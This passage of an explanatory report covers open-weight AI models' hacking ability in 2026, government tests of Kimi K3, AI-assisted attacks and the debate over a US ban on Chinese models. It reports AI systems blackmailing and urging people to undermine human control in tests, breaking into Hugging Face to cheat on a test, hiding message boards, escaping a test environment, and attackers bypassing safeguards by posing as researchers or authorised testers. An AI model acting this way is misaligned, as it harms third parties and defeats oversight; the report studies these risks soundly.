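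UK AISI's July study has no data on Lambert's other two claims, that few attackers would use such a model and that defenders would gain from it. Low prices remove one obstacle, but an extortionist still has to choose a victim and collect the money. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in shows that defenders can benefit, but one case can't show whether they benefit more than attackers.

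The ranges may also understate the danger, because they measure what a model can do without human help. Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tests frontier models' hacking ability, argues that criminals don't need a model that can complete an attack alone, because a person can take over where it stalls. He therefore argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open models are already dangerous enough, and that the debate should move beyond denying attackers access to frontier models.

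### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws. The company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security companies worked with the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

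Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and concluded that open models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On this measure, an open model nearly matched Mythos Preview within five months. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in its conclusion because it sells a closed competitor, but Le Fil IA reports that CAISI confirmed the conclusion in its own tests.

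Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag, using an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. GLM-5.3's score on this index matches that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. If the lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, those closed models date from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The two results may differ because they measure different skills. The lag also depends on whether developers could have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?* examined 17 benchmarks covering various abilities and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train for a public benchmark, deliberately or not, so a good score on one may overstate a model's general skill.

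For attacks on whole networks, the best evidence is UK AISI's December finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro does about as well as Mythos 5. On one of the test networks, the model started outside the network, with no passwords and only a vulnerable website to attack. Faisal reports that K3.1 Pro completed that attack once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did, though their average results were similar. UK AISI considers Mythos 5 representative of the leading closed models in June, so K3.1 Pro has very probably matched Mythos Preview at this kind of attack.

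The comparison is indirect, and Mythos Preview itself changed between tests. The version that UK AISI tested in April completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed it in six of ten and was the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower. In July, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, NIST reported. UK AISI did not test exploit development in December.

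UK AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July. Faisal puts it at about four and a half months. That figure seems to be based on K3.1 Pro's October launch. The weights came out in November, so attackers who wanted their own copy waited slightly longer.

The lag in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a broad index. When K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it had grown to 93 because no better open model had come out. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

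Raschka's figures are of little use for estimating how long defenders had to prepare for Mythos. They cover general ability, and they measure time only from when a closed model became available to the public, so a release restricted to a few partners would not count as the starting point.

### How defenders used the time

UK AISI thinks of the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get a comparable model that nobody monitors. In the case of Mythos Preview, defenders had a little under five months before an open model could write exploits about as well as it could. They had about seven months before the release of an open-weight model that could probably match it at attacking networks.

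A closed competitor arrived much sooner. About three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. GPT-5.5's release was less serious than an open release would have been, because OpenAI could still monitor and ban its users.

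Some defenders used the time to find and fix many flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 in critical software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both the AI models and better techniques for directing them, so other organisations with the same access might not do as well.

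These numbers count the flaws that defenders found or fixed, but they don't measure how many computers became safer. A fix protects people only after they install it, and until then it can help attackers by revealing where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Finding flaws faster therefore helps much less if fixes still reach users slowly.

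In June, before open models reached Mythos's level, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep such AI abilities from malicious users.

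So far there is little public evidence of the feared damage. Blanco reports that on October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert took this as a reason to doubt the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. ChinaTalk's *Cyber apocalypse now* reports Saxe's view that AI has so far favoured defenders. Saxe also expects governments to retrain open models such as GLM and Kimi into far more powerful weapons.

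Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both failed to break into Zero Energy, a hardened network with no planted way in, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Faisal reports that UK AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. By then, installing known fixes may no longer be enough to keep out an attacker with a downloaded model.

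## The testing and release of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, two government institutes, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI, published the results of a joint test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking but could sometimes attack a small company network by itself, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Neither institute had the power to delay the release, and Moonshot published the weights on July 27.

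Outsiders could test the model in the eleven days between its launch and the publication of its weights, while Moonshot could still hold them back. Earlier tests had come too late for that. CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking on December 12, 2025, five weeks after Moonshot released the model for download on November 6.

### Results on exploits and networks

The institutes used two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model is given the location of each flaw and has to build an attack that uses it. It earns credit for intermediate stages, such as crashing the program or gaining access to its memory. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The second test was The Last Ones, the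 simulated company network that UK AISI also used to measure how far open models lag.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 was therefore the best open model tested so far, but it was still far behind the frontier. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so K3's average of 17 steps understates the gap. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, the best two in six and seven of their ten attempts.

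The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The table therefore compares what the models can do, not how much help an ordinary customer would get. A criminal who can't get past a closed model's safeguards might learn more from K3, even though K3 is less capable at hacking.

### A scale for comparing models

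UK AISI and CAISI also placed K3 on a scale that combines results from many hacking tests into one number per model. The method is adapted from item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task, and in general a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds by 10^(*d*/400).

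Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and a 400-point lead multiplies them by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task about 91% of the time. If the weaker model succeeds 10% of the time, the stronger one succeeds about 53% of the time. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* wrongly describes 400 points as a tenfold increase in probability, which would turn a 50% chance into 500%.

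The scale allows comparisons between models that took different tests. On it, Chinese models have improved since early 2025 but remain behind American ones. K3's position is less certain than the others' because the institutes calculated it from ExploitBench alone, and all 41 ExploitBench tasks involve the same piece of browser software. If K3 is worse at attacking browsers than at other kinds of hacking, the scale understates its ability.

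### Reassurance and alarm

Journalists drew opposite lessons from the same results. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) led with the gap between K3's 32.2% and the American average of 76.2%. TechInformed led with the fact that an open model had completed a simulated network attack. Forkast later wrote that the release of the weights had "fundamentally altered the threat landscape".

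Shen's comparison is accurate, but an attacker using K3 doesn't need the best model, only one that is good enough for the target. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone told it to and gave it initial access to the network. Even with a success rate of one in ten, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts succeeds at least once about 65% of the time. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might set off alarms.

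Forkast's claim is harder to defend. GLM-5.2 was already public, so the risk K3 added was that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and occasionally completed the attack. That is a real increase, but the testers had given the model a network with no active defenders and a deliberate way in. Forkast also quotes the assessment as finding that K3 helped "without pushback". That phrase appears in The Decoder's article but not in the version CAISI published. CAISI's version says more narrowly that the safeguards didn't prevent K3 from attempting offensive work.

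Despite the gap, UK AISI warned that open models' growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

The disagreement was possible because nobody had decided in advance what result would be too dangerous. K3 would have failed a rule against publishing any model that can complete The Last Ones, but it would have comfortably passed a rule against publishing only models close to the American frontier. The assessment gave Moonshot, governments and companies better information, which each could interpret as they liked. It also gave defenders only four days' notice, far too little for most companies to repair anything.

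There is no sign that the assessment changed the release. It may have influenced Moonshot's later decision to reduce the hacking ability of its next model, K3.1 Pro, but the company attributed that decision to its own measurements.

The size of the gap also needs explaining, because K3 did much better on general tests than on these. The Decoder suggests distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained plenty of programming and very little about exploits. Distillation is a plausible explanation, but K3's results would look the same if Moonshot had spent less effort on security tasks. Either way, the gap did not protect anyone for long, since GLM-5.3 nearly matched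 Mythos Preview at writing exploits in August.

### Gaps in the assessment

UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment preliminary and said that the way K3 was hosted had limited them to a selection of tests. They tested only hacking, so their results don't cover biological weapons or loss of control. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw to exploit, so they didn't measure how well K3 finds new ones. They also reported no results for a version of K3 retrained for hacking, like the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had made a year earlier.

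Others filled in some of the gaps after the release. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the model's behaviour rather than its hacking skill. It compared K3 on Moonshot's service, with a filter and with the model reasoning before it answered, to K3 at an outside host with no filter and no reasoning.

The results depended heavily on the set-up. In a fictional scenario where the model has a chance to blackmail someone, K3 did so in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and in 22% to 26% at the outside host. Agarwal also found that K3 tried to talk people into undermining human control 7% of the time on Moonshot's service and 95% at the outside host. Both the filter and the reasoning changed between the two set-ups, so the audit can't separate their effects. But the results do show that a test of the developer's own service can be a poor guide to how the same weights behave elsewhere.

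At the outside host, K3 refused 86.5% of unsafe written requests and only 4% of harmless ones, so its readiness to attempt hacking didn't come from a general lack of refusals. Moonshot had apparently trained it to refuse many obviously harmful questions, but this training either didn't cover long hacking tasks or didn't work on them.

Agarwal also read 100 transcripts by hand, and in every one K3 wrote that it was taking a test. In 42 it named the published experiment that the scenario came from. Results from a model that recognises a test are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. However, recognising the test did not reliably make K3 behave well, since it usually recognised the blackmail scenario too.

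The audit was one person's work, and the model misbehaved in only one of three scenarios. Agarwal was also using OpenAI's models for comparison and scoring, and OpenAI revoked the access key for prohibited biological use because the tests contained questions about dangerous biology. Larger institutes may avoid this problem.

### How rarely developers test for open release

K3 got more outside attention than most open models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND paper by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It argues that most evaluation practices suit closed models and miss the distinct risks of open ones, and it proposes four criteria for evaluating open models. Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none.

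The reviewers proposed the four criteria themselves, so developers who did not meet them were not necessarily breaking an accepted standard. Tse and colleagues note that there is still no consensus about how to manage the risks of open models. But most releases meet none of the four criteria, so testing is still far from being able to replace restrictions.

Part of the reason is the resources that testing requires. Casper and colleagues point out that there are thousands of open models with different designs, that new ones appear constantly, and that tests involving retraining use a lot of computing power. A government institute can run such tests on the handful of models near the frontier, but it can hardly run them on every altered copy.

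Some developers publish substantial tests of their own. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, and reports results on 88 English safety tasks, with 16,458 scored answers for each model. It also tests the largest models on 311 tasks in which they can act, for instance by using a browser or writing code, and runs Kimi K3 through the same tests for comparison. This makes it easier to compare safety across developers, but the developer still chose the tests, and another AI model judged the written answers.

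Independent testers have also examined earlier Kimi models. CAISI examined K2 Thinking, and Agarwal cites an outside safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5 from 2026. Such evaluations let outsiders check a developer's claims, but like the K3 assessment, they don't oblige the developer to do anything.

Another kind of test measures how readily models help terrorists. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced a benchmark of 27 leading models on July 1, two weeks before K3's launch. The nonprofit put nearly 2,500 questions to them, with no follow-ups. About a third of the answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what is easy to find with a web search. The main weakness of the 2023 experiment with Llama 2 was that it lacked this comparison with web search.

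The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of answers they began with a refusal and then supplied the material anyway, so counting these answers as refusals could make the models look safer than they were. When the questioner claimed to be doing research, compliance with the same request rose from 17% to 42%. An attacker could often get help from these models by falsely claiming to be a researcher, without modifying the weights.

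Tech Against Terrorism found that openness did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, whose weights are public, both ranked among the safest. The benchmark also included two open models whose safeguards other people had removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The ranking of unmodified models therefore reflects how much care their developers took to make them safe, which others can undo after an open model is released.

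Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative minimum, since it asked only single questions in English and covered 26 of 151 kinds of terrorist misuse. That is a fair claim about the models' answers, but the results don't show that a third of would-be attackers would succeed with those answers, because a written plan can still fail in practice. The nonprofit doesn't want a ban on open models and would rather intervene where people distribute and evaluate them.

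### Attacks with open models in 2026

Tests measure how much models could help criminals, but the dispute over near-term harm is also about how criminals have used them. Between July and December 2026, security companies described many attacks that involved AI. The case for restricting release depends partly on whether the attackers needed open weights or could have done as well with a closed service.

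Chinese state-linked hacking groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model used, but that Chinese hackers like DeepSeek's models because they perform well and are easy to customise. Customising a model is much easier with access to its weights, so open weights may have helped the hackers. The groups might also have increased their attacks for other reasons.

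Attackers in a China-linked espionage campaign combined open and closed models. Cyber Security News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (2026) credits researchers at the company Hunt with the discovery. The security firm Deepwatch, in what appears to be an account of the same campaign, writes that the operators used DeepSeek V4-Pro to plan attacks and rewrite failed exploits, then used deception to get Anthropic's closed Claude Code to carry out the attacks. Withholding DeepSeek's weights would not by itself have prevented this, since the operators might have used DeepSeek's online service.

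Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking hacker who had set up DeepSeek to find and attack targets with almost no supervision. The hacker used the model through DeepSeek's own service. In a session from May, the model looked for vulnerable systems and switched from one product to a more promising one, but it didn't break into anything. The hacker stole data from three organisations manually.

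The hacker had tried Western models too. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was the hacker's. Unit 42 thinks the hacker chose DeepSeek because it had few safety controls. The important difference was therefore how strict each provider was. DeepSeek could have monitored and banned this customer without closing its weights, although a determined hacker could then have moved to another host.

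Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal data and demand payment, have also used hosted models. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a group that targeted about 62 organisations with commercial models on OpenRouter, the marketplace that also sells access to K3. A person approved each step. When a model refused, the operator rewrote the request as an authorised security test. Because the models were hosted, someone outside the group could in principle have monitored how it used them.

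Attacks that used AI often succeeded for other reasons. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes a criminal who scanned hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for one flaw, with no confirmed success. The break-ins that worked relied on leaked passwords and a single flaw that victims had not patched. The criminal's AI tool, OpenCode, is open-source software that can direct either open or closed models, so its use is not evidence that the model was open.

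One harm did depend on people downloading models. On November 27, the security firm malspark reported five "uncensored" models on Hugging Face rigged to infect the computers of people who ran them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) puts the total at 2,428 downloads. Two of the models accounted for four-fifths of these downloads but had contained the trigger for their hidden program for only a day, so the number of computers at risk may have been much smaller. The victims were users of open models, and a website can remove such files without restricting the original models.

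In the best-known AI attack of the period, OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face. TechNode (2026) calls the break-in the first publicly disclosed case of an AI model autonomously carrying out a real cyberattack.

### What the missing cases can show

Investigators did not establish in any of these attacks that someone had run an open model privately to escape monitoring, or had retrained one to remove its refusals. These two dangers most clearly distinguish open weights from a badly supervised service. The lack of such findings is some evidence that attackers in 2026 mostly found hosted models good enough.

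Unit 42's case and the OpenRouter case came to light because the attackers had accidentally exposed their own servers. Investigators might well have found a privately run model there, but they found that the attackers were using hosted ones. This makes the evidence stronger than if every case had come from AI providers, which can see misuse only on their own services. In May, for example, one provider, Google Cloud, published a prompt in which an attacker posed as a router-security expert to get a model's help.

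Two careless attackers are still a very small sample, and more careful ones leave less evidence. When a ransomware gang attacked a group of British schools in September, Baciu inferred in *3AM Hits European Schools* that the attacker was using AI from the way it corrected failed commands. The attacker made minor changes and complete rewrites in about the same time, which would be unusual for a person. But the investigators had no access to the attacker's machine, so they couldn't tell which model it was or whether it ran locally. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some attackers take over AI models that belong to other people, so even a correctly identified server may belong to another victim.

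If criminals carried out 20 attacks with privately run open models, and investigators had a 5% chance of identifying the model in each attack, there would be about a 36% chance that they identified none. The absence of identified cases is therefore compatible with a fair number of attacks, though it would be surprising if there had been hundreds.

A few months without a disaster are even weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. If K3's release had raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack to 10%, there would still be about a 97% chance of no such attack in the first four months. Greenblatt estimated the extra risk from biology at somewhat more than 0.1% a year, and a yearly risk of 0.1% would most likely lead to no pandemic in a century. The absence of disasters so far is evidence against predictions of immediate and frequent disasters, but not against predictions of rare ones.

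AI-assisted crime is a real problem. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that a single campaign stole more than 50,000 passwords, keys and similar secrets. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, extremism or mass violence, and these cases are linked to more than 70 deaths. Its announcement doesn't separate open models from closed ones, and a link to a death doesn't mean that the AI caused it.

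Supporters of open weights can fairly say that openness itself has done less documented harm in hacking than many people feared, though they can't say this about sexual images, where modified open models are the main tool. The evidence on hacking could also change quickly, because K3 was already out of date by the autumn. By early December, open models that could write exploits about as well as Mythos Preview had been public for only about three months, and K3.1 Pro for one.

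## The proposed American ban on Chinese open models

In July 2026, Kimi K3 revived the idea of banning American companies from using Chinese open models, which American officials had already dropped once. Opponents argued that a ban would make the world less safe because attackers would ignore it, defenders would lose useful tools, a few companies with closed models would gain too much power, and other countries would build on Chinese technology.

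These arguments are mostly strong against a ban on using a model but weaker against a limit on publishing one, which would keep a dangerous model off the internet. But the United States can't by itself impose that limit on a Chinese developer.

### What officials considered

No official published a plan for a ban. Much of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). They said the administration considered four measures in 2025, but officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked them all. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and K3 strengthened the position of those who saw Chinese models as a security threat. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, listed several newer ideas in Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026).

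| Measure | Intended effect | Who considered it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's Entity List | Americans would need a licence to use their models | Commerce in 2025, the Treasury secretary in 2026 |
| Security advisory | Discourage companies from using Chinese models | National Security Agency and the White House cyber office, 2025 |
| Executive order on hosting | Hosts would have to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | White House, 2025 |
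| Supply-chain rules | Restrict Chinese open models | Commerce, 2025 |
| Declaration of a national emergency | Restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models | Unnamed officials, 2026 |
| Procurement ban | Keep Chinese models out of government systems | Unnamed officials, 2026 |

In public, senior officials made a narrower complaint about distillation. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign companies of exploiting American models, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. In July he accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, but defended open models and ordinary distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on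 China* (2026).

Some members of Congress had gone further. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a bill against Chinese AI. Lawfare criticized the bill for defining AI so broadly that it covered search engines and weather forecasts. Another bill, the ENFORCE Act of 2024, could in effect have stopped American developers from publishing weights, according to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*.

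In June 2026, Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu warned against banning open models in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. They mentioned a congressional proposal on AI but named no bill that would ban open models. They feared that the new mood in Washington would lead to one, deliberately or by accident. In July, Lambert (2026) predicted in *6 months to live for open models* that the government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay open models meaningfully more capable than GLM-5.2, probably within six months.

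By late November, the United States had not banned Chinese open models. The White House left open models out of its new testing framework in August, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and more capable models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out without any American restriction. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that officials were by then discussing a much milder measure, which would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

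Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives are also investigating American companies that use Chinese AI. They wrote to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, and to the maker of the programming tool Cursor, which built one of its models on a version of Kimi. The government itself has used a Chinese model on a website for searching proposed federal regulations.

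The warnings about a ban have therefore been a false alarm so far, like some of the warnings about open models. The policy analyst Anton Leicht wrote at the time that nobody was really trying to ban open models. He overstated this if Axios' sources are right about the 2025 proposals. The campaign against a ban may also partly explain why no ban followed.

### Whether attackers would get the weights anyway

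Lambert argues that criminals could still obtain the models very easily unless China banned them too. According to a report reposted on Slashdot, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told CNBC that a complete ban is "ultimately impossible" because the weights are freely available online. Amodei also thinks a ban on use by American businesses would not reach the attackers.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, disagrees that enforcement is hopeless. People need a site like Hugging Face to download the weights from, or a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and American law reaches all these companies. Governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people break the law. MacCarthy expects a ban would likewise drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would not want them. He calls a ban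 on open models in general "a terrible idea" and would ban only those that fail a safety assessment.

He is right that a ban can be useful without stopping everyone. The attackers that investigators identified in 2026 mostly used hosted models. Removing a model from American hosts would have inconvenienced the ransomware gang that bought access through OpenRouter, but would not have affected the hacker who used DeepSeek's own service.

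The comparison with guns is less convincing, because a gun can't be copied. When police seize a gun, there is one fewer in circulation, but anyone who still has a copy of a model can make more. MacCarthy accepts that American law is hard to enforce against foreign hosts and customers, and relies on other governments, above all China, to cooperate.

People who give up when a download becomes illegal are probably the least dangerous. Suppose a ban deterred 80% of would-be attackers, but the other 20% accounted for 90% of the expected harm. The ban would then prevent only 10% of the harm. A ban might still be worthwhile against fraud, where many unskilled criminals each do some damage, but it would be a poor defence against a biological attack, which requires only one determined group.

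A less restrictive measure would be to require hosts to monitor their customers and expel attackers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, argues that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to stop abuse. Under this rule, hosts could also have caught the ransomware gang, and Airbnb could keep its customer service agent. The main weakness, as with a ban, is that attackers could move abroad or run the model themselves.

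Lambert also objects to using a ban to buy time. In *Lessons from the hacks* (2026), he writes that a ban would only "delay the inevitable", because somebody would eventually build an equally capable model and ignore the rules. In the meantime, he thinks, people would feel less pressure to prepare. But in April he had welcomed the lag between closed and open models because it gives people time. A few more months would be worthless only if the ban made defenders complacent enough to waste them, and he gives no evidence that it would. His argument works better against a ban on American use, which would cause no delay because Moonshot would still publish its models.

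### What defenders would lose

The main example of a Chinese open model helping American defenders is the investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that models OpenAI was testing broke in to cheat on the test. Lambert adds that the models set up hidden message boards to share what they had learned, and that OpenAI sometimes did not notice a hack for weeks.

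Hugging Face's investigators ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines after a closed model's guardrails blocked their work. This kept the records of the intrusion private and prevented outside companies from interfering.

A ban on using Chinese models would have forbidden Hugging Face, an American company, from using GLM-5.2 unless the law made an exception. A limit on publishing future models would not have prevented this use, because GLM-5.2 was already available.

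American open models are a partial substitute for Chinese ones. By Raschka's count, a defender restricted to American open models in early December would have been about three months behind the best Chinese open model in general ability. That is a real disadvantage, but not a severe one for work that GLM-5.2 could already do in July.

In Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026), more than 200 companies argued that open models help defence by letting a large community find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. In Anthropic's reply, Amodei wrote that broad access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers, and he thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

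In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, responds to the argument that good people need the same dangerous model as bad people. He considers equal access a bad outcome because it might favour attackers, who can do a lot of damage before defenders finish repairing their systems. He thinks defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it sooner.

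The Hugging Face case doesn't refute this, because the investigators were analysing an attack that had already happened. They needed a model that was good enough for that work and wouldn't refuse it, whereas a defender trying to find flaws before attackers do benefits from having the stronger model. Closed providers could meet the investigators' need by approving security teams in advance, though a company that hadn't applied would still lack access on the day of an attack.

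Supporters of open models also point out that closed models caused the worst incidents of the summer. MacCarthy reports that Anthropic's models attacked three organisations and that Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during testing. Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems. Lambert concludes that leading laboratories don't watch their models closely enough, and that outsiders need open models near the frontier to study the problem.

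The cases show that closed weights don't guarantee control, but OpenAI could still shut its model down. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had permanently deactivated it, according to a journalist quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. Nobody could do this with a published model. For research, Mowshowitz prefers Neil Chowdhury's suggestion that companies let researchers examine a model's internal workings without publishing the weights. This could preserve much of the research benefit, although companies would choose who studies their models, and the weights might leak, as LLaMA's did.

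### Dependence on a few closed companies

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Lambert and Xu describe Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly, with open models as the only counterweight. They object that Anthropic made its most advanced model less capable when customers used it to improve other models.

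A ban would affect small companies first. On July 22, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies warned that a ban would be "a tax on intelligence", according to the Atlantic Council. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. In October, the three most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, but this suggests many customers would have to switch models.

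The signatories of the July 24 letter presented concentration as a safety problem too. In a passage quoted in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), they say that outsiders may be unable to detect when a closed model fails, and that relying on a few such models creates "single points of failure". The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had just illustrated this risk by cutting off every customer's access. The government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

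This is the best of the four arguments because it doesn't depend on guesses about attackers, but it has limited force against a ban on Chinese models. Americans could still use open models from Nvidia, Meta or Reflection and closed ones from Google, so they would not be left with only Anthropic and OpenAI. They would lose the cheapest models near the frontier, and those two companies would face less pressure to lower prices.

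Mowshowitz thinks open weights could eventually lead to more concentrated power. If models became capable enough for private individuals to threaten a state, he expects governments would respond with mass surveillance or worse. He therefore thinks withholding those models would leave people freer. That is plausible for the models he has in mind, but Kimi K3 could not reliably attack even a small network. His argument supports limits based on a model's capabilities, but not a ban on weak models just for having a Chinese developer.

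Dean Ball of OpenAI made a different argument against open models. He called them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models, and warned that they would lead to "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service. Microsoft now publishes the letter defending open weights, but according to the Atlantic Council article, its chief executive said in 2000 that the open-source operating system Linux had the characteristics of communism.

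If Ball's point about investment is right and cheap open models slow the development of more powerful ones, people who fear losing control of future AI might count that in favour of openness.

### Influence over the technology

Lambert and Xu warn that if America restricted open models, the rest of the world would turn to China's. Most governments, universities and startups can't afford to build a frontier model, and many don't want to depend on an expensive closed one. Just Security therefore argues that ending American open-weight development would push them to Chinese models without slowing China.

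This argument is strong against a law like the ENFORCE Act, which would have restricted American publication, but much weaker against a ban on American use of Chinese models. Under such a ban, a Brazilian university could still choose between Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron, and American developers might gain customers at home who would help pay for better open models.

The ban could still do indirect damage. Cursor built on Kimi, and the news company Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen for its own use. If the ban stopped American companies from doing this, they would have to start from weaker models than their foreign competitors. Lambert also fears that the ban would cut American researchers off from work that the rest of the world shares.

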